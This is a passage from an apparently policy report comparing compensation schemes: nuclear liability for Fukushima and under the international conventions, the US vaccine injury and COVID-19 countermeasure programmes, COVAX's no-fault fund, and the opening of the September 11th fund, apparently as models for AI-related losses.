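How much the state gets back depends largely on TEPCO's future earnings. The company plans to set aside about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and dismantling the plant, according to Adnkronos' *TEPCO Submits New Biz Reconstruction Plan* (2026). The Japan News puts the total cost of the accident at about ¥23 trillion, or 46 years of such payments, though TEPCO does not have to bear all of it.

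TEPCO's shareholders and customers pay its share of the cost, and other electricity companies and their customers pay part of the rest. Taxpayers bear the risk that the government is never repaid. TEPCO expects each reactor it restarts to add about ¥100 billion to its yearly earnings. This gives the government a financial interest in restarting reactors whose safety it also regulates.

### Why the capped system had more money ready

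American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay, but it would have made far more money available than Japan's law did. The $47.8 billion limit for three reactors at one site is some 30 times Japan's ¥120 billion. Even that would not have covered the damages at Fukushima, which the Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts at more than $90 billion. Congress would have had to decide whether to pay the remaining $42 billion or more.

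Japan's unlimited liability gave victims a legal right to full compensation, but a company can pay only from what it owns, earns or can borrow. The rule still helped victims, because TEPCO continues to owe compensation 15 years after the accident and puts its profits towards paying it, whereas American reactor owners would owe nothing above their cap. Japanese electricity companies later asked for a cap of their own, with the state responsible for anything above it. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, says the request failed because local residents and the wider public would have found a cap hard to accept.

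State support also made payment fast. By late October 2012 TEPCO had paid ¥1.33 trillion, or about $17 billion at the 2011 exchange rate. In the first two years after a similar accident, the American pool could raise about $14.6 billion if the yearly limit on premiums applied separately to each of the three reactors, but only about $5.2 billion if it applied once to all three. Victims in Japan received this money because their government could raise trillions of yen and chose to do so, which another government might not have been able or willing to do.

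### When the harm crosses a border

Foreign victims may have no claim under the law of the country where the accident happened. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 deal with this problem. Both make the operator alone liable and require it to have insurance or similar cover. Only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and they must treat foreign victims the same as citizens.

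The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, in April 1986. Fallout spread across much of Europe, and governments restricted sales of milk, vegetables and livestock. Farmers abroad had no treaty to claim under, and the Soviet Union did not compensate them. Some governments, including West Germany's and the United Kingdom's, paid their own farmers instead. Cancers from radiation can take decades to appear, but the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the end of 1991.

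Japan did not belong to a nuclear liability convention in 2011 either, so the outcome of a claim from abroad was uncertain. If a fishing company in another country had lost sales because of Fukushima, a Japanese court would probably have heard its case but might have applied the law of the company's own country. The company could also have sued at home, but to collect from TEPCO's assets in Japan, it would have needed a Japanese court to enforce the judgment. The court would have refused unless the company's country enforced Japanese judgments in return.

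After Chernobyl, governments linked the Paris and Vienna conventions in 1988 and later strengthened both, according to WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* reports that the 2004 amendments to the Paris Convention took effect only in 2022. Operators under that convention must now accept liability of at least €700 million, less than 1 per cent of the damages at Fukushima.

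In 1997 governments also agreed the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which adds an international fund. The country where an accident happens must first make available at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or a little over £300 million. If that is not enough, all the member countries contribute to the fund, though no country has ever called on it. *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (Shanks, 2025), a statement to Parliament by the British energy minister, puts the fund's size at about £120 million, of which Britain would pay £6.6 million.

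The convention came into force in 2015 and has 12 members: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom (which joined on 1 January 2026) and the United States. The members have about 45 per cent of the world's operating reactors, according to Energy Jobline (2025), but France, Russia and China are not members. In January 2026 the members agreed to stop charging countries without reactors, in the hope that more would join. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) calculates that this would cost the fund only about £4,000, since 90 per cent of the money depends on how much nuclear capacity each country has. The change will take effect once every member has ratified it.

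Half of the fund must go to victims outside the country where the accident happened if that country's liability limit is below 600 million Special Drawing Rights, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) explains. That half would be about £60 million. If fallout caused £6 billion of damage in neighbouring countries, it would cover 1% of the damage.

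The convention's legal rules probably help foreign victims more than its fund does, because they establish who is liable and which court hears the claim. The rules also protect exporters of reactors and parts from lawsuits. But once the operator's cover and the fund run out, foreign victims depend on the government of the country where the accident happened, as Fukushima's evacuees did, except that foreign victims cannot vote in that country's elections.

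## The US vaccine injury programme: a tax, a table and a special court

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program uses a tax on each dose to pay people injured by routine vaccines. For most of them, it replaces a lawsuit against the manufacturer. The programme has decided more than 26,000 claims since 1988, so it provides much more evidence than Price-Anderson about how injured people fare when they claim from a fund.

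### The lawsuits that threatened supply

Congress acted because it feared that lawsuits would leave the country short of vaccines. Most of the trouble concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which parents blamed for seizures and brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed only nine product-liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

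Many of these claims may have been mistaken, as geneticists later traced a number of the supposed brain injuries to rare forms of epilepsy. But a company has to defend itself against weak claims as well as strong ones, and DTP earned its makers so little that they lost far less by giving it up than the public did.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 let families claim compensation without proving fault and protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. The programme began taking claims in October 1988.

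### One petition, from filing to payment

Suppose a man gets a flu shot in his upper arm. His shoulder starts to hurt that evening, and a year later he still cannot lift his arm above his head. He must go through the programme before he can sue the manufacturer, or the pharmacist who gave him the shot, for more than $1,000.

A claimant has three years from the first symptom to file, and the injury must have lasted more than six months or required surgery in hospital. If a vaccine kills someone, the family must file within two years of the death and four years of the first symptom.

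Someone who claims a vaccine injury files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims, naming the health secretary as the opposing party. The manufacturer takes no part, so nobody has to argue about whether it was careless. The health department must publish a notice of each petition within 30 days, and the monthly list in the Federal Register (2026) gives each petitioner's name and the city where they were vaccinated.

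The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how the claim then proceeds. Medical reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the health department, read the man's records. Justice Department lawyers then tell the court whether the government accepts his claim. A special master, one of eight officers whom the court's judges appoint for four-year terms, decides whether the man is entitled to compensation and, if so, how much. There is no jury and often no hearing. Either side can appeal, but the higher courts rarely overturn a special master's findings of fact.

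An award for an injury covers medical care, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The total has no cap, so a child who needs lifelong care can receive millions. If a vaccine kills someone, the estate receives $250,000. Congress set both $250,000 figures in the 1986 Act and has never raised them, although prices have roughly tripled since.

The fund also pays the man's lawyer, even if he loses, as long as he filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis for his claim. The lawyer may not charge him anything else or take a share of the award. This makes it easier to find a lawyer for a small claim, but lawyers also risk little by filing weak ones.

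Once the special master has decided, the man can accept the judgment and give up his right to sue, or reject it, forgo the money and sue in an ordinary court. If the special master has not decided within 240 days, the man may also withdraw his petition and sue.

Petitioners rarely used this exit until lawyers began preparing suits against Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one lawyer who had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. In one case, the chief special master refused to pay the lawyer's fees of more than $10,000, because the petition had been a formality and the client's symptoms had started before she was vaccinated. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people who had missed the programme's filing deadline could not sue Merck either, so the programme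 controls access to the courts even for people who never wanted compensation from it.

### When the law presumes causation

The man's claim is fairly easy because his injury is on the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must appear. The Table has included shoulder injuries from vaccination since 2017. If his pain began within 48 hours in the shoulder that received the shot, and no earlier problem or other condition explains it, the law presumes that the shot was the cause. The government can defeat the presumption only by proving that something else more likely than not caused the injury. He needs good medical records but no expert to explain how a needle can damage a shoulder.

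Margaret Althen had a harder case. She received a tetanus vaccine in 1997 and then developed optic neuritis, an inflammation of the nerve that connects the eye to the brain. The Table did not list this injury for tetanus vaccines, so she had to prove that the vaccine had caused it. A special master rejected her claim because she could not produce published research that supported the link. In *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for the programme, held that she did not need such research. A claimant whose injury is not on the Table must show three things:

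- a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury
- a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for this person's injury
- a suitable interval between the vaccination and the first symptoms

The claimant must still show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, but the court said close calls should go in the claimant's favour. This helps people with very rare injuries, which even a large study may miss.

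Under this generous standard, the fund will sometimes pay people whose illness only coincided with a vaccination. Suppose an illness strikes 5 in every 100,000 people each year, and 100 million people get a flu shot. About 380 of them will develop the illness within four weeks of the shot by chance alone. All of them could show a suitable interval between the shot and the illness, and if a doctor can offer a respectable theory, it is hard to tell them apart from people the vaccine did injure. At Three Mile Island, the same kind of uncertainty left the cancer patients with nothing. *Althen* shifts some of the risk of error from the claimant to the fund, which makes sense when the fund can afford it and a wrong refusal would ruin somebody.

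### Who gets paid, and how quickly

By 1 August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics*, people had filed 30,096 petitions. The programme had found 13,310 of them compensable and dismissed 13,360. It had paid about $5.6 billion, of which roughly $650 million went to lawyers.

These totals make a claimant's chances look about even, but they include more than 5,000 autism claims, nearly all of which failed. Families filed most of those before 2006. Among the later petitions that the court has decided, 74 per cent succeeded:

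| Outcome of petitions filed 2006–2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government conceded | 4,010 | 27% |
| Claimant won a court decision | 534 | 4% |
| Settlement | 6,506 | 43% |
| Dismissed | 3,920 | 26% |

The success rate has been even higher recently. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85 per cent of which led to compensation.

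About six in ten successful claims end in a settlement, in which neither the government nor the court accepts that the vaccine caused the injury. The number of awards may therefore overstate vaccine injuries, because some settlements compensate injuries the vaccine didn't cause. It may also understate them, because some injured people never file. The programme has compensated only about two people per million doses distributed from 2006 to 2024, though HRSA's summary rounds this to one.

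Congress first set a target of one year for decisions, then shortened it to 240 days in 1989. The average has always been far longer. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half without the autism claims. HRSA now puts the average at two to three years.

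The main constraint is staff. The law still allows only eight special masters, although annual filings rose by 62 per cent between 2015 and 2025. In September 2025 more than 3,400 petitions were waiting. The special masters had closed about 1,300 in the previous year, and at that rate the backlog would take over two and a half years to clear.

Lawyers have also become more expensive relative to what claimants receive. Over the programme's life, the fund has paid lawyers 13 cents for every dollar it has paid to claimants, but the annual figure rose from 10 cents in fiscal 2016 to 45 cents in fiscal 2025. Total fees nearly tripled over those nine years, while the average award fell from about $334,000 to $138,000. Adults with flu-shot injuries now dominate the caseload, and a claim for a sore shoulder can need nearly as much legal work as a much larger one. The 45 cents excludes the cost of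 the special masters, the government's lawyers and its medical reviewers. At Three Mile Island, the insurers spent 69 cents on expenses for each dollar of compensation, so the programme's advantage over litigation may be smaller than it looks.

The programme has enough money at present. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, or $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The trust fund held $4.7 billion at the end of November 2025 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). That would cover nearly 23 years of spending at the 2025 rate. In the first two months of fiscal 2026, the fund received $30 million from its investments and $18 million from the tax.

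The programme covers a vaccine only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress taxes it, and the health secretary adds it to the Table. COVID-19 vaccines have not completed these steps, and claims over them go to a separate, much less generous fund.

### Does immunity make vaccines less safe?

The tax does little to reward safety. A manufacturer that develops a safer measles vaccine pays the same 75 cents as one that does not. Until 1997 the rate varied by type of vaccine, from 6 cents a dose to $4.56 for DTP, but two companies selling the same type still paid the same rate. If people cannot sue a manufacturer either, it needs some other reason to improve its products.

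The Supreme Court faced this question in *Bruesewitz*. Hannah Bruesewitz started having seizures within a day of a DTP shot in 1992, when she was a baby, and had more than 100 in the next month. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995, a month after the health department removed her condition, residual seizure disorder, from the Table. They lost in the programme, rejected the judgment and sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have sold a safer design.

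The case depended on the meaning of "unavoidable" in the 1986 Act, under which a manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it. The Court disagreed by six votes to two. Justice Scalia reasoned that one can always imagine a different design, so the protection would almost never apply under the parents' reading. He also thought Congress had left out design deliberately, since it had mentioned preparation and warnings. A family can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning, but courts throughout the country must now reject claims that the company should have designed a better vaccine.

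In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor wrote that this left nobody responsible for making sure that manufacturers keep up with advances in science. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but not usually whether the company could have made a safer one. A court hearing a lawsuit over design considers that question, and it can force the company to hand over internal documents that a regulator never requested.

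The majority replied that Congress had given this job to regulators. The FDA licenses vaccines and can withdraw them, and the 1986 Act requires doctors and manufacturers to report suspected injuries. Justice Breyer added that specialists are better placed than juries to judge whether a safer design would protect people just as effectively. Vaccine design often involves a trade-off between safety and protection. For example, the newer whooping cough vaccine causes fewer reactions than the one in DTP, but its protection fades sooner.

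Regulators have acted on some real dangers without help from juries. In 1999 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants led the CDC to suspend its recommendation of a new rotavirus vaccine within a year of its launch, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Federal advisers also moved the country from live polio vaccine, which paralysed a few people each year, to an inactivated one. More recently, Peter Hotez of Baylor College of Medicine says in KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*, monitoring detected a clotting disorder that affected about 1 in 500,000 recipients of one COVID-19 vaccine.

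These examples show that regulators can find and remove a dangerous product, but Sotomayor was more concerned about companies that never develop a better one. The history of whooping cough vaccines gives limited support to either side. Japan adopted the gentler type in 1981, but American babies did not start to receive it for their first doses until 1996. Manufacturers faced many lawsuits for the first seven years of that delay, and the programme protected them for the other eight. Neither lawsuits nor regulation seems to have produced a safer design quickly.

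The case for immunity is therefore strongest where regulators monitor a product closely and will act on what they find. The same was true of the liability cap for reactors. An additional weakness of the vaccine programme is that the FDA, the CDC and the compensation programme all answer to the health secretary.

### Five thousand claims on one theory

The programme's hardest test followed a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. (The journal retracted it in 2010.) Annual filings rose from 215 in fiscal 2001 to 2,592 in fiscal 2003, and eventually more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Separate trials would have occupied the special masters for decades.

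In 2002 the chief special master grouped the claims into the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. Families could file a short petition without medical records and wait while a committee of their lawyers gathered evidence on whether vaccines could cause autism. The committee settled on two theories: that the MMR vaccine and thimerosal together could cause autism, and that thimerosal alone could. Thimerosal is a preservative containing mercury that manufacturers used in some vaccines other than MMR. Three special masters each heard one test case on each theory.

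They rejected the first theory in all three cases in February 2009 and the second in March 2010. Appeals failed. Under *Althen*, claimants did not have to produce published studies, but their experts still had to be believable. The MMR cases depended heavily on a laboratory that claimed to have found measles virus in the children's intestines, and the government's experts showed that its results were unreliable. Large studies in several countries had also found no link.

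The rulings did not bind the other families, who could continue with different evidence, but few did. The programme dismissed 4,342 petitions of all kinds in fiscal 2011 and 2012, more than in the previous 14 years combined. It still paid the lawyers in many of these cases, making 1,020 payments for dismissed petitions in fiscal 2012.

The government did compensate one child, Hannah Poling, whose claim had originally been a candidate for a test case. It conceded that vaccines had aggravated her underlying mitochondrial disorder, a fault in how cells produce energy, and that the resulting brain damage included features of autism. The government had accepted only that one child met the criteria for a different injury, but campaigners treated the concession as an admission that vaccines cause autism.

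Six test cases were an efficient way to resolve thousands of claims, and the families got a full hearing of the best evidence their lawyers could find. But some of them waited ten years, and other claimants waited longer because of the backlog. The method suited this dispute unusually well because almost every claim depended on the same scientific question. It would have helped much less if each child had received a different product or suffered a different injury.

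### Whoever controls the Table

The special masters could reject the autism claims because autism was not on the Table. If it had been, the law would have presumed that the vaccine caused the autism, and the government would have had to prove another cause in each child's case. Since the cause of a particular child's autism is usually unknown, the government would have lost many of these cases on the same scientific evidence.

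The health secretary can change the Table by regulation. The secretary must consult the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, a nine-seat body of doctors, lawyers and members of the public, then publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing. Opponents can challenge the result in court. In January 2021, the outgoing Trump administration published a rule to remove shoulder injuries from the Table, but the Biden administration rescinded it. Petitions rose from 1,192 to 2,057 that fiscal year, probably because lawyers hurried to file before the rule took effect.

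Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary in 2025, has said he wants to change the programme. *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table*, a newsletter from that group, reports that he called the programme "very heartless" in July 2025 and suggested in September that he could add symptoms common in autism to the Table. In January 2026 he removed four members of the advisory commission. Another campaign group, the Informed Consent Action Network, has since petitioned him to add more injuries. Unless he finds the petition frivolous, he must start the process of adding them or publish his reasons for refusing.

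Adding autism to the table could empty the trust fund within a few years, and people with well-established vaccine injuries would then depend on Congress to raise the tax. The CDC estimates that about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds has autism, which implies more than 100,000 children in each year's births. The fund's whole balance would pay about 34,000 claims at the average award for fiscal 2025, or about 6,300 at the fiscal 1993 average of $743,000, which dates from before adult flu claims dominated the caseload. When the secretary adds an injury, the 1986 Act also gives people two years to claim for cases going back eight years.

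Kennedy has also used other powers that affect the programme. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending that all children get several vaccines, including those for flu and rotavirus. A federal court blocked key parts of the changes in March, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. In October the department opened a clinic to study people who report health problems after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. Better reporting could help the programme, because the Table should follow the evidence. Hotez says the existing monitoring works well and sees the new measures as an attempt to sow doubt. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee, another expert body dating from the 1986 Act, has not met since 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

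A secretary can also change who gets paid without changing the Table. He is the opposing party in every case, so his department decides which claims to concede and has a large say in which ones the government settles. Concessions and settlements account for 95 per cent of the successful claims filed since 2006. A secretary who wanted to protect the fund could contest nearly every claim, and one who believed that vaccines do widespread harm could concede claims that the evidence does not support. Claimants can take contested cases to a special master for a decision, but special masters have much less opportunity to check a secretary who concedes too much, because neither side would argue that the vaccine was harmless.

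## COVID-19 vaccine injuries: two funds for a worldwide emergency

If the man with the injured shoulder had received a COVID-19 vaccine instead of a flu shot, he would have had to apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) rather than take his claim to a special master. The CICP is a federal fund for people injured by products used in a public health emergency. By June 2026, it had received more than 14,000 COVID-19 claims and found 109 eligible for compensation. People in 92 poorer countries and territories could apply to the COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program, which was backed by a private insurer and tied each payment to the national income of the claimant's country.

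### Immunity by declaration

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary issue a declaration that protects people and companies from lawsuits over making, distributing or administering a "countermeasure" such as a vaccine, drug or test. The secretary issued the COVID-19 declaration in March 2020, nine months before vaccination began in the United States, and later amendments extended it to the end of 2029. This immunity is separate from the FDA's emergency authorisations, according to *HHS Secretary Kennedy terminates EUA authorization declarations for certain drugs*, a post on thevaccinecourt, a blog about vaccine injury claims. Kennedy has set end dates for the declarations behind those authorisations, but companies keep their immunity for products that have ordinary FDA approval.

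The Act makes an exception for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone, but it is very hard to use because a claimant generally cannot sue the manufacturer unless the government has already taken enforcement action against it. Courts have also read the immunity broadly. chellee's *The Two-Part Government Shield*, a blog by a patient who campaigns against the Act, reports that a federal appeals court applied it in July 2026 even to a clinical trial volunteer's breach of contract claim against AstraZeneca.

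That leaves the CICP as the only remedy. Its rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*, are worse for the man with the sore shoulder at almost every step. He must file within a year of the shot, but the older programme allows three years from the first symptom. If a side effect takes eight months to appear, he has four months left to connect it to the vaccine, find out that the CICP exists and apply.

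No injury table covers COVID-19 vaccines, so the claimant must prove that the shot directly caused the injury. The evidence must be "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific", and the timing of the symptoms alone is not enough. Under *Althen*, claimants in the older programme can succeed without published research. That matters a great deal with a new vaccine, because researchers may need years to confirm a rare side effect.

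HRSA decides whether the claimant is eligible and how much he receives, whereas in the older programme its reviewers only advise on claims. He cannot appeal to a court. If he wins, the CICP pays some of his lost income and the medical bills that nobody else has covered, but nothing for pain and suffering or for a lawyer.

### What happened to 14,000 claims

The CICP was not ready for the pandemic. The program received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 related to COVID-19, according to GAO, the federal audit office. By June 2024, three and a half years after vaccination began, HRSA had decided only a quarter of all the claims filed with the program.

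It has since decided more than half. These are the totals at 1 June 2026 from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), with the middle column calculated by subtraction:

| | COVID-19 | Other emergencies | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 14,152 | 608 | 14,760 |
| Awaiting a decision | 6,745 | 11 | 6,756 |
| Decided | 7,407 | 597 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible | 109 | 40 | 149 |
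| Paid so far | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Denied: medical records missing | 2,944 | 137 | 3,081 |
| Denied: deadline missed | 2,633 | 40 | 2,673 |
| Denied: proof insufficient or no covered injury | 1,457 | 225 | 1,682 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 | 155 | 419 |

Only 1.5 per cent of the COVID-19 decisions went in the claimant's favour, compared with 6.7 per cent of the others. About 11,000 of the COVID-19 claims concern vaccines. The rest concern other products, such as drugs, or do not make clear which product the claimant blames.

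In 76 per cent of the denials, the claimant had missed the deadline or HRSA did not have the medical records it required, so most denials were not judgements about whether the vaccines caused injuries. Unlike the older programme, this one does not provide a free lawyer to help with the paperwork, which probably explains some of the missing records.

The programme is also strict with complete, timely claims. HRSA has judged the medical merits of about 1,566 COVID-19 claims and accepted 109, or 7 per cent. The older programme has compensated 74 per cent of the claims filed since 2006 that it has decided. The rules must account for some of this gap, but some must also come from the claims themselves, since a lawyer can turn away a hopeless case before it reaches the older programme, and many of that programme's awards are settlements.

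Americans had received more than 670 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023. If one dose in a million had caused a serious injury, about 670 people would have been injured, six times as many as HRSA has found eligible. The number of successful claims is therefore a poor measure of how many people the vaccines injured.

Successful claimants often receive little. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (thevaccinecourt, 2026) describes four new awards for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. One was a death benefit of $370,376, and the other three totalled about $22,300, an average of about $7,400. Across the whole programme, another 14 people proved their injury but received nothing because they had no expenses that the CICP could pay.

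HRSA has recently decided claims faster but made hardly any more payments. *HHS launches a vaccine injury overhaul after years of failure*, a newsletter from the campaign group interestofjustice, reports that HRSA had denied 8,002 COVID-19 claims and paid 63 by 1 September 2026. Over three months, denials had risen by 704 and payments by three. At that pace, HRSA would need more than two years to clear the 6,084 claims still waiting.

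### The missing injury table

The health secretary could have made many of these claims easier by publishing an injury table. The PREP Act allows a table for any countermeasure, and HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program* (2021) created one for smallpox vaccines and treatments in August 2021, when COVID-19 claims were already arriving.

In July 2026 news emerged that the health department was planning a table for COVID-19. The department plans to propose it in November 2026 and take public comments until January 2027, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, a news brief from the University of Minnesota. The department has not said which injuries it will include, but myocarditis is a likely candidate, since there is good evidence that the vaccines occasionally cause it in young men. Claimants had sued in May to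 force the department to publish a table. According to chellee's blog, a judge has put that case on hold until 18 February 2027 while the department writes the rule.

A table would help people who have a listed injury but cannot prove its cause. It could also help some people who applied too late, because the programme's rules generally allow another year to file when a new table covers an injury. It would not help people whose medical records are missing.

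Kennedy will decide what goes on the injury table, and he once called the COVID-19 vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made". Richard Hughes, a lawyer quoted in Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, thinks a table could be useful but warns that Kennedy might adopt an unsound one and then argue that no court can review it. Injured people worry instead that a table covering only a few immediate reactions would leave everyone else with the present standard of proof, and they too might have no way to challenge it. In the older programme, people who oppose a change to the table can go to court.

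### COVAX: a fund before the first claim

COVAX was an international scheme, led by the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, that bought COVID-19 vaccines and distributed them among countries. Ravelo reports in *COVAX to pay for COVID-19 vaccine-related injury* that manufacturers would not supply COVAX without indemnities, which are promises that somebody else will pay if injured people make claims. The governments receiving the vaccines would have had to pay, and many could not afford to. COVAX created its compensation fund largely to solve this problem.

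The fund covered serious injuries from vaccines that COVAX distributed in 92 low- and middle-income economies, initially up to 30 June 2022. It did not cover vaccines that a government had bought for itself, so two people in the same country could receive the same brand of vaccine and have different rights if they were injured. WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* calls the fund the only international one of its kind, but the University of Oxford (2023) also lists one for AVAT, the African Union's vaccine purchasing scheme.

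Claimants applied online and did not have to prove causation as a court would require. Investigators could gather information locally, and a panel decided whether the vaccine was the most probable cause of the injury, a much easier standard to meet than the CICP's. Claimants could appeal to a second panel, though still not to a court.

The money was to come from a levy of 10 US cents on each dose (Cullinan, 2021, *COVAX Planning Per-Dose Vaccine Levy To Fund Compensation Scheme*). The insurer Chubb provided $150 million of cover (European Pharmaceutical Review, *$150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*). A 10-cent levy would raise that sum from 1.5 billion doses. If the average award were $25,000, it would pay for 6,000 people, or four for every million doses. The older American programme has compensated about two people per million doses, so the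 cover looks adequate for rare injuries. But the money would have run out quickly if one of the vaccines had been much more dangerous than the trials suggested.

There is little public information about how many people have claimed from the COVAX programme or how much it has paid. Its rules look considerably more generous to claimants than the CICP's, but people cannot claim from a programme they have never heard of. That may have been a serious problem where few people have ever claimed compensation for a medical injury.

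Both arrangements protected manufacturers early. In the United States, this took only a declaration. Paying injured people required trained staff, medical evidence and thousands of individual decisions, and the vaccine supply did not depend on it once manufacturers were safe from lawsuits. COVAX had a stronger reason to arrange payment early, because a promise of indemnity from a government with no money would have been worth little. WHO and Chubb announced their agreement in February 2021, the month COVAX made its first deliveries.

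This suggests that a legislature should arrange compensation at the same time as it grants immunity. It could make the immunity depend on the fund's performance, for example by letting people sue if they have waited a year for a decision. The older vaccine programme lets people sue after waiting 240 days, but the CICP has no such rule.

### What a death is worth in different countries

The COVAX programme paid a lump sum based on this formula:

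Award = GDP per person × 12 × harm factor

GDP per person is the economic output of the claimant's country divided by its population. The harm factor ranges from 0.1 to 1.5 depending on the injury's severity, and FDAnews' *WHO Compensation Program for COVID-19 Vaccine Side Effects Launched* gives its expected average as 1.0.

If the panel applies a factor of 1.0 to a death, an Indian family would receive $25,195, based on India's 2019 GDP per person of $2,099.60. In Ethiopia, where the figure was about $850, the family would receive $10,200, or about 40 per cent as much for the same loss from the same vaccine. At the highest factor of 1.5, the awards would be $37,793 and $15,300.

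An American family receives $370,376 from the CICP, nearly 15 times the Indian award and 36 times the Ethiopian one. Relative to national income, however, the American payment is the smallest. It equals a little over five years of American GDP per person (about $70,000 in 2021), while the COVAX award equals 12 years of GDP per person in the claimant's country.

Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped to run COVAX, defends the formula in its explainer *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme* as generous, fair and a reflection of the local cost of living. Adjusting for the cost of living is reasonable if the payment is meant to replace lost earnings or buy care from local nurses, since wages are lower in poorer countries. It is less reasonable for imported medicines or a wheelchair, which may cost as much in Addis Ababa as in Delhi, and it doesn't justify paying less for grief or pain. The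 formula can't treat these losses differently because it produces a lump sum that, according to the University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS*, doesn't distinguish between economic and other harm.

The formula also ignores differences in income within a country. A banker in Mumbai and a farm labourer in Bihar would receive the same amount for the same injury, even though their earnings may differ by more than the average incomes of India and Ethiopia do. The programme therefore did not consistently replace what people had lost. Varying payments by country but not by individual income is simple to administer, but it is hard to justify on principle.

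Paying every family the same amount would mean either cutting some families' payments or spending more overall. If a vaccine killed 1,000 people in India and 1,000 in Ethiopia, the formula would pay $35.4 million in total. Dividing that money equally would give each family about $17,700, which is $7,500 more than the formula gives an Ethiopian family and $7,500 less than it gives an Indian one. Paying everyone the Indian amount would cost $50.4 million, and paying everyone the American death benefit would cost about $741 million, nearly five times the fund's insurance cover.

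The choice would also affect safety if manufacturers had to pay for the injuries their vaccines caused. Under the COVAX formula, preventing a death in Ethiopia would save a manufacturer less than half as much as preventing one in India. A flat levy per dose avoids this because the manufacturer pays the same amount wherever injuries happen, but, like the American vaccine tax, it does little to reward safety.

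A worldwide fund could instead pay the same amount for every death or permanent disability, then add the local cost of care and lost income. This would cost more than the COVAX formula unless the common payment were low, and someone would have to assess each person's losses. COVAX chose the simpler formula even though it had donors and a levy to draw on. No worldwide payer exists for losses from AI.

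## The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund: public money after the event

The nuclear, vaccine and COVAX schemes all settled who would pay before the injuries happened. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund after the attacks and paid for it entirely with federal money. In less than three years, the fund awarded $7.05 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured survivors. Congress later reopened the fund for people made ill by the dust and debris, and the reopened fund has awarded more than twice as much.

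### The bargain of September 2001

President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on 22 September 2001, 11 days after the attacks. Its main purpose was to save the airlines, which faced about 3,000 death claims and claims for destroyed buildings. The Act capped each airline's liability at the amount of its liability insurance. Later laws extended similar limits to other possible defendants, including airport security companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001*.

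A limit alone would have left families competing with property owners for the insurance money. The Act therefore offered them a second option. People physically injured in the attacks, and the families of those killed, could claim compensation from the federal government without proving that an airline was careless. Congress set no ceiling on the total or on any single award. The attorney general appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer, as special master, to write the rules and decide the claims.

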